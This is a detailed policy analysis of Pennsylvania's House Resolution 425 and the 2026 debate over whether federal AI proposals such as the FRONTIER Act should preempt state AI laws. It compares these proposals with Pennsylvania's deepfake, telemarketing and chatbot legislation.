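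The Chamber sometimes confuses this cost with the cost of regulation itself, as in its complaint about House Bill 95. After the House passed the bill 124–78, a later edition of PA Chamber's *Last Week in the Legislature* objected that it would expose businesses to litigation by letting private citizens sue under the state's consumer-protection law. That risk would exist even if Pennsylvania were the only state with an AI law, so it doesn't come from a patchwork of state laws. A uniform federal statute that allowed private lawsuits would create the same risk in all fifty states. A company that objects to the lawsuits wants a weaker rule, and uniformity will help only if the federal rule is weaker.

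Riggleman's memo doesn't estimate what inconsistent AI laws would cost. In the related debate over privacy, supporters of federal preemption have often cited a figure from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. In 2022 it estimated that if all fifty states had different privacy laws, businesses could spend more than $1 trillion over ten years complying with the laws of states other than their own, including about $200 billion for small businesses.

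The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of AI laws. It extrapolates from the expected cost of early privacy laws, such as California's, to a privacy law in every state, but only about twenty states have passed comprehensive ones. Privacy laws also apply to nearly any large business with customer records, while many AI laws cover only one activity, such as political advertising or companion chatbots. The foundation's funding is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, though it does not make the estimate wrong. The assumption that all fifty states would pass laws accounts for much of the total.

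### Small businesses

The claim that small companies suffer most rests on fixed costs. Suppose reviewing one state's AI law costs $5,000 in legal fees, and ten states pass different laws. The total is $50,000 for a company of any size, which is 5 percent of revenue for a business with $1 million in annual sales and 0.005 percent for one with $1 billion. These figures are invented, but any cost that does not grow with a company's size takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.

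Legislators can respond by exempting small firms. Colorado's 2024 law excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from duties such as writing impact assessments, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

Exemptions solve only part of the problem. A small company still has to find out whether it is exempt in each state, which is one of the fixed costs the exemption should have removed. It may also buy its AI tools from a large vendor that raises prices to cover its own compliance. The Chamber's argument is about companies like a start-up that sells hiring software in thirty states, but most small businesses are in a very different position, more like a Pennsylvania restaurant that uses a chatbot to take reservations.

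### Whether a federal law would cure it

The Chamber asks for a uniform federal framework with "strong guardrails". The federal proposals differ greatly in how much of that they would deliver.

| Type of federal law | Effect on differing state AI rules | New protection for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Bare moratorium | Blocks them for a set number of years | None |
| Ceiling preemption | Blocks rules that exceed the federal standard | The federal standard, everywhere |
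| Floor preemption | Leaves stricter state rules in force | At least the federal standard, everywhere |

Only a federal ceiling would give the Chamber both things it wants, and only if Congress set the standard high enough to count as strong. In its summary of the committee vote, the Chamber also complained of "uneven protections", which suggests it wants a federal standard of some kind. A moratorium alone would make protections even only by preventing every state from enforcing its own AI rules.

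No version would remove all the variation between states. The 2025 proposals and the White House framework would all have left at least some general state laws in place, and fraud and negligence law differ from state to state. Companies would also have to litigate over which state AI laws had survived, as critics of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise warned. A clearly written federal ceiling would reduce the number of rules in the long run, but the first few years could be more uncertain than under the existing state laws.

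The history of data-breach notification laws suggests that companies can operate under differing state laws for a long time. California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell customers about stolen personal data in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one, with different deadlines and definitions. Congress never replaced them with a single national law. Large companies either follow the strictest rules or track all fifty states' rules in a chart that they still pay lawyers to update. This is evidence against predictions that differing laws will stop an industry from growing, but also that Congress can leave the problem unsolved for more than twenty years.

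### The case for state rules

Haddock's strongest point was that Congress had not passed a general AI law, and events later in the year supported him. In August 2026 no federal AI framework had advanced out of committee, although the White House had published its blueprint in March (The Sentinel, *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, 2026). In mid-September no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (St. George, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). The U.S. House then went home early and would not return until after the November midterm elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went*, 18 September 2026).

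Congress's inaction is a good argument against a bare moratorium, because a ban on state rules would leave many uses of AI without any rules written for them. It is a weaker argument against preemption as such, because states would need another reason to keep their own rules once Congress passed a serious national standard. Supporters of a moratorium can also reply that Congress may have decided existing law is enough for now, but that is hard to believe after 99 senators voted in 2025 to let states keep regulating AI.

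State AI laws could make federal action more likely. AI companies facing several demanding state laws have a reason to want a national statute and to accept some duties in return. If Congress blocked the state laws first, the companies would have less reason to bargain.

Many opponents of the 2025 ban wanted both federal and state rules. One group of organisations told Congress that Americans deserved "both meaningful federal protections and the ability of their states to lead", as quoted in WITF's *Pa. officials demand Congress remove AI regulation ban from GOP’s federal budget* (2025). This position is a better reply to Day than Haddock's, because it would still hold if Congress acted.

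### Whether states are faster

States as a group have moved faster than Congress. Pennsylvania enacted its deepfake law, Act 125, in 2024, the year before Congress passed the Take It Down Act. With fifty legislatures, at least one is likely to respond early to any new problem, and the others can copy its law.

This is less help to people whose state legislates slowly, as Pennsylvania did in 2026. Gonzalez (2026) reported in October, in *As Pennsylvania’s Legislature Wraps Up Its Session, Many Bipartisan Bills Are Poised*, that the General Assembly was on course to pass its fewest individual bills in a session since at least 1973. Counting bills is a rough measure, because legislators can put many changes into one bill. But the delays affected AI too. The House took almost a year to pass House Bill 1925, on AI in health care, which left the Senate only a few weeks of the session to consider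 it.

On Monday 28 September, the first day of voting in either chamber for two and a half months, the House passed a bill on children's use of AI "companion" chatbots, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

Pennsylvania's legislature can respond quickly, but it often doesn't. The better argument for state action is that fifty state legislatures are more likely to produce an early law than Congress alone. That argument holds even if Pennsylvania is slow, but it weakens the claim that Pennsylvanians in particular lose protection whenever Congress blocks state laws.

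### Local needs and experiments

The sponsors of HR 425 also argue that a single national approach may not suit every state. The best examples involve local industries or resources. Tennessee protected musicians' voices because music is so important to Nashville. In Pennsylvania, data centers compete for particular supplies of electricity and water. In early October, Ciresi announced House Bill 2821, which would require a municipality to hold a referendum before approving a high-impact data center, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *News Center*.

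But data centers are a poor reason to oppose the White House framework, because it would leave states their zoning powers. Local differences are harder to find for many of the other harms HR 425 lists. A biased hiring program hurts job applicants in Erie and Phoenix in much the same way. Voters in different states may still disagree about how much protection applicants should have, and they are entitled to choose differently. That argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on states having different needs.

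The Ohio House of Representatives' *Concurrent Resolution No. 31* gave another reason, calling the states "laboratories of democracy". The phrase goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought a state should be able to try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. If the policy fails, other states can avoid it.

Colorado's AI law fits this idea fairly well. The state passed it in 2024, met strong objections from companies, and later rewrote it. If Congress had passed the same law, the whole country would have had to go through the same process. But the experiment also burdened companies outside Colorado, which spent time preparing for duties that then changed. Brandeis's condition holds best for rules on local uses of AI, such as in schools or hospitals.

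In a spring 2025 survey of about 3,100 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The pollsters did not ask whether Congress or the states should write the rules, so the Chamber could cite the result in support of a national standard and Haddock could cite it in support of state laws. The result is stronger evidence against a moratorium with no federal replacement, though respondents were not asked to choose between such a moratorium and a patchwork of state laws.

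### The House vote in September

HR 425 stayed on the House's list of pending business after the committee vote. FastDemocracy recorded no action on it between 29 April and mid-May, and the summer break explains some of the remaining delay.

On 29 September, Ortitay filed amendment 4356 to the resolution, according to legislative records published by the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus (2026). The next day the caucus announced, under the headline "Pa. House OKs Haddock measure", that the House had approved a resolution affirming the state's right to regulate AI. Targeted News Service's copy of the announcement begins by describing a Haddock resolution that urges Congress to suspend efforts to pass a moratorium on state-level AI regulation, which nearly matches the opening of HR 425's title. Given this wording and the amendment filed a day earlier, HR 425 was almost certainly the measure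 the House approved.

Haddock said the resolution recognised AI's economic potential and reaffirmed "the right and responsibility of Pennsylvania's government to pass legislation regarding AI". His description matches the recitals and the first of the five actions in the printed text.

The caucus's summary includes neither the vote count nor the outcome of Ortitay's amendment. The approved wording may therefore differ in places from the version that left committee, though it clearly kept the request to Congress. It is unclear whether any Republicans supported the resolution on the floor.

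The House voted on several other AI measures that week. On the same day as HR 425, it passed House Bill 1925 by 144–59, so at least around 40 Republicans must have voted for it, and one of its lead sponsors, Joe Hogan, is a Republican. Also on 30 September, Ciresi's committee approved House Bill 2534, sponsored by Ortitay and Ciresi, which would require companies that offer generative AI to embed data showing where content came from. Republicans were therefore helping to write and pass state AI laws in the same week the House asked Congress not to block them. The dispute over HR 425 was more about the federal government's role than about whether Pennsylvania should regulate AI.

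The approval made HR 425 the stated position of the Pennsylvania House. If the chief clerk sent the copies promptly, they reached the U.S. House while its members were away for the elections.

HR 425 advanced more easily than HR 81, the copyright resolution. The committee approved HR 81 with every Republican vote, but the House laid it on the table in June 2025, setting it aside without deciding on it, as Open States' *HR 81* (2025) shows. HR 425 received no Republican votes in committee but still reached the floor. The majority party largely controls which measures come up in the House, so the minority cannot prevent a vote by opposing a measure unanimously, and bipartisan support in committee does not guarantee one.

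### House Resolution 637

Around the time the House approved HR 425, a member filed another AI resolution addressed to Congress. House Resolution 637 would urge Congress "to pass Federal legislation that would regulate frontier artificial intelligence models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The approximate filing date is inferred from the resolution's number, since the House numbers its resolutions in order and HR 637 falls between two dated 29 and 30 September in the calendar.

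The caucus's copy of the House calendar shows, in an entry dated 15 October, that HR 637 also came through the Communications and Technology Committee. It gives the title but no sponsor or text, so what follows is based only on the title.

The two resolutions are consistent in principle, since HR 425 asks for a federal framework and Congress could regulate frontier models without taking any power from the states. For example, Congress might require developers to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and let Pennsylvania require them to send the results to the state's emergency agency too.

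HR 425 and HR 637 would conflict if the sponsor of HR 637 wanted Congress to be the only regulator of frontier models, because Pennsylvania would lose part of the authority that HR 425 claims for the General Assembly. The title of HR 637 does not mention state law. If the federal statute did not mention it either, a court might find field preemption, so a member who supported both resolutions would have good reason to ask Congress for a savings clause.

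HR 637 might have appealed to some opponents of HR 425, because Day wanted the federal government to take the lead and the Chamber wanted national standards. HR 637 also concerns the building of models, where the argument for national rules is strongest. However, the White House framework would not obviously satisfy HR 637, because it relies on industry standards and existing regulators, which falls short of a promise to regulate the most capable models.

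The House had several chances to vote on HR 637 after 15 October. On 21 October it adopted more than a dozen resolutions, most of them ceremonial. One of them, HR 563, concerned a study of driverless vehicles. It had left the same committee on 30 September, and the House adopted it 118–85. The House adopted more resolutions on 9 and 10 November, but HR 637 was still on the caucus's calendar at the start of December, with no vote recorded.

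By then it had almost certainly lapsed. Under the state constitution, representatives' terms begin on the first day of December after an election, and unfinished business does not carry over from one term to the next. The Express' *As Pennsylvania’s legislature wraps up its session, many bipartisan bills are poised* (2026) reported that a long list of stalled proposals would likewise have to start again in 2027. The House will need a new resolution to ask for federal regulation of frontier models. HR 425 needs no further vote, but it records the view of the House elected in 2024, and the members elected in November 2026 may take a different one.

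## Federal proposals and lawsuits since April 2026

By late November 2026, Congress had passed no statute preempting state AI laws, and no court had ruled on the administration's theories for overriding them. Colorado had rewritten the only state law that the executive order singled out. In June, the leading U.S. House bill's sponsors wanted to block some state laws for three years, but by November one of them wanted to let states exceed the federal standard, which is close to what HR 425 requests.

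### The lawsuits over Colorado's AI Act

According to Lawfare, Colorado's 2024 act would have required many businesses, including ones outside the AI industry, to assess their AI systems for racial, gender and other bias. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over the act.

The best indication of the federal objection is the executive order's theory that bans on "algorithmic discrimination" make AI models less truthful. That theory applies to only part of the Colorado act. A duty to avoid discrimination might make a lender change its software's scores, but a duty to assess the software only requires the lender to measure and record any differences. A challenge to the assessments would need another argument, such as that the state was forcing companies to express opinions about their own products.

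A company like xAI could make that free-speech argument, but the federal government could not claim that Colorado was restricting its speech. An equal-protection argument would suit the Justice Department better. The act did not treat a company's use of AI to increase diversity as discrimination, so a challenger could argue that Colorado forbade unequal treatment in one direction and allowed it in the other.

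No judge ruled on the dispute. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement law that Broadband Breakfast described as "notice-based", which suggests that a company's main duty is now to tell people about automated decisions. EPIC, the privacy group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once a state repeals the disputed rule, so the replacement probably ended most of the dispute.

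The administration therefore got a weaker state law without having to prove that the old one was illegal. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because companies had objected to the act since 2024, legislators had already postponed it once, and Polis had supported a federal moratorium. The new law might still not satisfy the administration, because the order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may force companies to disclose information.

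### The June draft

Three weeks after Polis signed the Colorado replacement, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

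The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it exempted laws on the use or deployment of models. Lawfare had argued for a similar division when California was considering an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. It reasoned that one state's rules on how companies build models are likely to affect AI development everywhere, so Congress should make those rules.

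The division between development and use is hard to apply to some laws. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law is plainly about development. The draft would also preempt part of another California law on watermarks in AI-generated content. A watermark appears when someone uses a model, but the developer may have to build it in beforehand, so a state could describe the requirement as a rule about either stage.

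In return for limiting state AI laws, the draft offered more federal regulation than the 2025 moratorium had. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have had to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. LawAI compared the transparency and reporting duties to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models.

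The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented this as raising the leading state rules to "nationwide standards". The office also said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The word "federalize" caused some confusion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that the draft would not override the Illinois law. For a company, the federal version might look much the same, and state attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcement. But the Illinois legislature could not have strengthened its own rules during the three years.

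That was the main complaint of Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had already begun an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state. Carson said the draft turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". That was accurate for laws on development. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, since the draft created federal duties and exempted state laws on use. Still, a child-safety law that made companies test a chatbot before release might count as a law on development.

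The Tech Oversight Project also published polls of the two sponsors' districts. According to Gizmodo, 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and 63 percent of Trahan's felt the same way about laws in their state. The word "weaken" makes these results poor evidence of what voters thought of the draft, because supporters would say the draft extended California's rules to the whole country.

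### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on the policy statement that the executive order had requested. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks before the vote.

Whether state AI laws conflict with federal law is disputed, because Congress has banned deceptive business practices but has not passed a law specifically on discrimination by AI systems. The argument for a conflict is weakest against a notice law like Colorado's replacement, because telling a loan applicant that software made the decision does not deceive anyone.

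EPIC replied in comments on 31 July that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The FTC could answer that it is only describing what Congress's ban on deception already does. That would preserve the preemption theory but make the FTC's statement less important, because judges can read the statute for themselves.

A company that Pennsylvania sued under an AI law could still cite the statement as a defense, and the state would have to spend money responding. A legislator who already disliked an AI bill could cite it too. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

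### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (federal H.R. 9925), on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. The 74-page bill has the same six sponsors as the draft. In an announcement from Obernolte's office, sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called it "a targeted bill" with uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It divides their developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below it. The amounts in the table cover the previous 36 months.

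| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, such a model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

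The lower revenue threshold closes a gap in the June draft, under which a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could have avoided the main duties.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to stop building, releasing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. States could help enforce the bill's ordinary duties, but not these emergency orders. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Because state participation would be voluntary, this arrangement would avoid the commandeering problem in *Murphy*.

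### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states and local governments from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Risk transparency:** what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety practices and test results
- **Outside auditing:** assessment of a developer's work on those risks by anyone else, including any state requirement to obtain certification before releasing a model
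- **Incident reporting:** developers' reports to any government body about safety or security incidents, such as stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves

This list covers much less than "development", the term used in the June draft. But Section 9 has no expiry date, so the sponsors have replaced a broad three-year ban with a narrow permanent one. HR 425 does not clearly apply to the new bill, because the resolution's requests to Congress mention only moratoriums.

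According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors aimed the clause at existing laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the word "new" makes it less certain that the clause covers them. If "new" means adopted after Congress passes the bill, the three laws would survive. If it means additional to the federal duties, a state could keep rules that match the federal ones but not stricter rules. The summary and the words "adopt or enforce" both count against the first reading, though a judge might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "new".

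The ban also covers companies that the federal duties would not. Section 9 defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. The first two areas concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. The third is wider, because it covers incidents "involving an AI model" and includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation". If Pennsylvania required the makers of medical AI to tell the state when a safety feature failed, a company with 30 employees could argue that Section 9 blocks the requirement, even though the FRONTIER Act would not make that company report anything.

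Pennsylvania could put the same duty on hospitals instead. The bill's savings clauses preserve four kinds of state law:

1. Generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.
2. Laws on how deployers and users employ AI, including consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws, if they put no duties on developers over building, testing or releasing models.
3. Laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI.
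4. Rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The second clause would protect a rule for hospitals that buy AI software. But a hospital that trained its own model would be both developer and deployer, and the bill excludes only an entity that is "solely a deployer". The fourth clause mentions only state governments, so a Philadelphia ordinance requiring the city's AI suppliers to report security failures would have weaker protection than the same rule for state agencies. The hypothetical "Made with AI" law would be safe because it regulates advertisers and falls outside all three areas.

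Section 9(b) also does not mention some stricter laws, such as a direct limit on what a developer may release. A state might therefore be able to ban the release of a model that gives instructions for making a biological weapon, but not to require the developer to hand over tests showing whether the model does so. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted states to keep only the stronger power. A company would argue that the emergency-order system preempts such a ban by implication. The savings clauses might not help the state, because they limit the preemptive effect only of "this section", not of the rest of the bill.

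Section 9 also has no delayed effective date, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its disclosure rules for those companies months before the federal replacement took effect. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that postpones preemption until the federal duties begin.

Opponents of the June draft disagreed about the new bill. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, supported it, according to a Trahan announcement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had forbidden retaliation against whistleblowers. Whistleblowing is not one of the three areas in Section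 9, so states could probably keep their own protections for employees who report dangers.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action in September.

### The Senate in the autumn

Senators were working on a separate proposal. Negotiators wanted it to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported from a Reuters story on 14 September that their draft would also override state AI laws.

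A duty of care could replace more state law than the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, because it would govern what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the same reason, it would give residents of a state like Pennsylvania more protection in exchange for the lost state powers. How much that protection is worth would depend on who could enforce the duty. If only a federal agency could sue, residents would have to rely on that agency to act.

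Senator Maria Cantwell, who had helped remove the 2025 moratorium, proposed her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". By October, the debate in Washington was more about whether states could add to federal rules for the most advanced models than about whether Congress should regulate those models.

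Congress did not settle that argument before the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass by election day was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The Pennsylvania House approved HR 425 two days later.

### The midterms and the turn towards a floor

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the election result to leave the differing state AI laws in place but thought it could lead to a federal standard.

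On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revision calls for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. The full text was still to come, according to the copy of her announcement from Targeted News Service. The announcement calls the revision "her updated" act, so it is not evidence that Obernolte had accepted the change.

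Three other members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day: Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open, with civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support matters because a federal minimum standard will need Republican votes. But Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, and an outline is not enough to determine exactly which state laws would survive.

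Both proposals are closer than the earlier preemption proposals to the federal framework that HR 425 requests. HR 425 probably did not cause the change. Trahan had been under pressure over preemption since before she published the June draft, including from an advertising campaign in her state, and the elections gave Democrats less reason to offer Republicans a ceiling on state AI regulation.

Under a federal floor, courts would have to decide whether a state law is more protective, a question that a ceiling mostly avoids. Suppose federal law required developers to report every serious incident within three days, and Pennsylvania required a report within one day, but only for incidents that injured someone. Neither law is clearly stronger as a whole. A court could instead compare them rule by rule, applying Pennsylvania's deadline to incidents that caused injuries and the federal deadline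 to all others. That would preserve more state law, but companies would have to follow parts of two systems, which supporters of preemption want to avoid.

Congress would also have to say who makes the comparison. Under the federal law on electronic fund transfers, an agency can decide whether a state's rule gives consumers more protection. The equivalent official in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. An administration hostile to state AI laws could then decide that few of them give more protection. Judges would be more independent, but states might wait years for them to rule.

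The new majorities will not be able to enact a floor alone. A statute that set a floor and left stricter state laws in place would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sponsored the July bill with its permanent ban.

Republicans will be in a weaker position than in 2025, when they controlled the committees that wrote the moratorium and could use reconciliation to avoid a filibuster. If neither party can pass its preferred version, state AI laws will stay in force. States would then keep the freedom to regulate AI that the sponsors of HR 425 want, but the sponsors would not get the federal framework they also ask for.

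The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January 2027, when H.R. 9925 and every other unfinished federal bill will lapse. Supporters of preemption could still try to attach it to a must-pass bill, as they tried to do with the defence bill in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account of the past year's preemption efforts mentions no such attempt in the current defence bill. An attempt would again need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to provide them when they expect to control both chambers within weeks.

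## Pennsylvania's AI laws measured against the federal proposals

Pennsylvania's main AI laws punish people who use fake images, voices or messages to abuse or deceive others. None of them regulates how companies build AI models. The federal proposals would therefore have blocked little of what Pennsylvania has enacted, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked several bills that the state House passed in 2026.

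### Fake sexual images

Governor Josh Shapiro signed Act 125 on 29 October 2024, and it took effect on 28 December, according to the law firm Orrick. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 125* (2024) extends three existing crimes to AI-generated images.

One of them concerns intimate images. Pennsylvania already made it a crime to share a nude or sexual image of a current or former partner in order to harass, annoy or alarm that person. Act 125 forbids sharing an "artificially generated sexual depiction" of anyone with the same kind of intent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and five if it shows a minor. For real photographs, the offence still covers only partners, so someone who harasses a coworker with a real nude image may not commit it, even though someone who uses a fake one does.

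The act also makes it a crime to distribute, possess or intentionally view realistic AI-generated sexual images of children. A first offence is usually a third-degree felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The third change applies to minors who send each other sexual images.

AI developers have a limited exception to the child-abuse offence. Without it, a company that found illegal images while checking its own product might be prosecuted for possessing them. A company that learns of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the national reporting system.

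Attorney General Dave Sunday filed the first charges involving AI in a sexual abuse case in April 2025, according to The Keystone's *Creating deepfakes with malicious intent will soon be a crime in Pennsylvania*. By November, his office had charged at least six people with felonies under the act. That figure may leave out cases that county prosecutors brought.

A case from before the act exposed another gap. Investigators found that two students at Lancaster Country Day School had used AI in 2023 to make nude images of 48 female classmates and 12 other acquaintances. Administrators reportedly did not report the images because state law did not clearly require it, according to News From The States' *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*. Senator Tracy Pennycuick presented Senate Bill 1050, meant to close the gap, for a final Senate vote on 19 November 2025.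 The bill concerns people who must report child abuse, such as school staff, so a federal law on AI companies would probably not affect it.

### Forged likenesses and deceptive calls

Pennycuick also sponsored Act 35, which created the crime of digital forgery. Erie News Now's *Bill criminalizing AI deepfakes goes to governor's desk in Pennsylvania* reported that legislators sent it to Shapiro while Congress was still considering the ten-year moratorium. He signed it on 7 July 2025, six days after the U.S. Senate voted to remove the moratorium, and the act took effect 60 days later.

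Pennsylvania's *Act 35* (2025) defines digital forgery as creating and distributing a fake image or voice recording of a real person as genuine, without that person's consent and with intent to defraud or injure someone. The fake must seriously misrepresent the person and be likely to deceive a reasonable viewer or listener. The maximum sentence is five years, or seven if the forgery is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. A caller who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money would face the higher maximum.

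A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that he took reasonable steps to tell the audience the material was fake. Act 35 also exempts constitutionally protected activity, including much political satire, and anyone who provides or develops the technology used. Prosecutors therefore cannot use it against the company that sold the voice-cloning software, even if the company did little to prevent fraud.

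Senate Bill 992, a July 2026 state law, forbids telemarketers to defraud or mislead people with any technology, including synthetic or computer-generated messages. It also requires companies to get written consent before making robocalls with a recorded or artificial voice. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Pennsylvania Strengthens Telemarketing Protections* (2026), the law took effect on 19 October. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or $3,000 if the consumer is 60 or older. Recipients can also sue for their losses or $100, whichever is greater.

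Officials have also put more effort into enforcement. Shapiro announced an AI Enforcement Task Force in February 2026, according to PAcast's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* (2026). In June the state Senate created a separate task force on protecting children from digital harm, led by the attorney general's office, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Reacts to Pa. Senate, House Actions on Legislation* (2026).

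### The House bills of 2026

The House sent the Senate four more AI bills in 2026, but none was among the 30 House bills that became law on 22 October. The Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus listed no later action on them through late November, so they almost certainly lapsed when the session ended.

House Bill 95, which passed 124–78, would have required advertisers to disclose certain AI-generated or synthetic content. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry thought committee amendments had improved the bill but still opposed allowing private lawsuits. It also warned that businesses would need to review more of their advertisements and keep more records.

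House Bill 2314 had much wider support and passed 198–3 on 3 June. It would have given the attorney general a year to start a public education campaign on AI, and required a report to legislators within a year after that. Joseph Ciresi, who sponsored the bill with Jason Ortitay, said in the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House greenlights AI safety education effort* that people should understand risks including misinformation, emotional dependency and harmful advice. The bill would not have restricted anyone's use of AI, so none of the federal proposals would have affected it.

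House Bill 2006, on AI "companions", was more contentious. It would have required chatbot operators to follow safety protocols and make disclosures, with fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day. The committee approved it 14–12 along party lines, the same split as on HR 425, but on the House floor 30 Republicans joined all the Democrats to pass it 133–70.

Ciresi told the House that 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 were using companions, and that some chatbots had given users sexually explicit information or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts. Ortitay replied that a company would have to learn every user's age to obey the law, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported. The company would then have a record of which users were children. This is a serious drawback, since the record could put children at risk if the company sold or lost it. The bill's sponsors could have reduced the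 danger by requiring companies to delete the evidence of age after checking it. The PA Chamber objected that the bill was more prescriptive than similar laws elsewhere and would add to the patchwork.

House Bill 1925 concerned AI in health care. Its sponsors first proposed requiring insurers, hospitals and clinicians to disclose their use of AI and leave final decisions about care to a person. The House amended the bill before passing it, so the details may have changed.

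### The Joint State Government Commission's report

Several of these bills match ideas in a report from the Joint State Government Commission, the General Assembly's research agency. The House requested the study in House Resolution 170 of 2023. The 389-page report, released in January 2026, drew on a committee of 20 advisers from universities, industry and government, according to Penn Today. The advisers adopted their recommendations by consensus, so some advisers may not have supported every one.

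City & State's *5 takeaways from new state government report on AI* (2026) summarised the main recommendations:

- **Personal data:** Companies should collect only what a transaction needs and let people opt out without losing the service. People could sue over fingerprints, voiceprints and similar data taken without consent.
- **Disclosure:** Organisations should say when they use AI for hiring, college admissions, health care, insurance and political messages.
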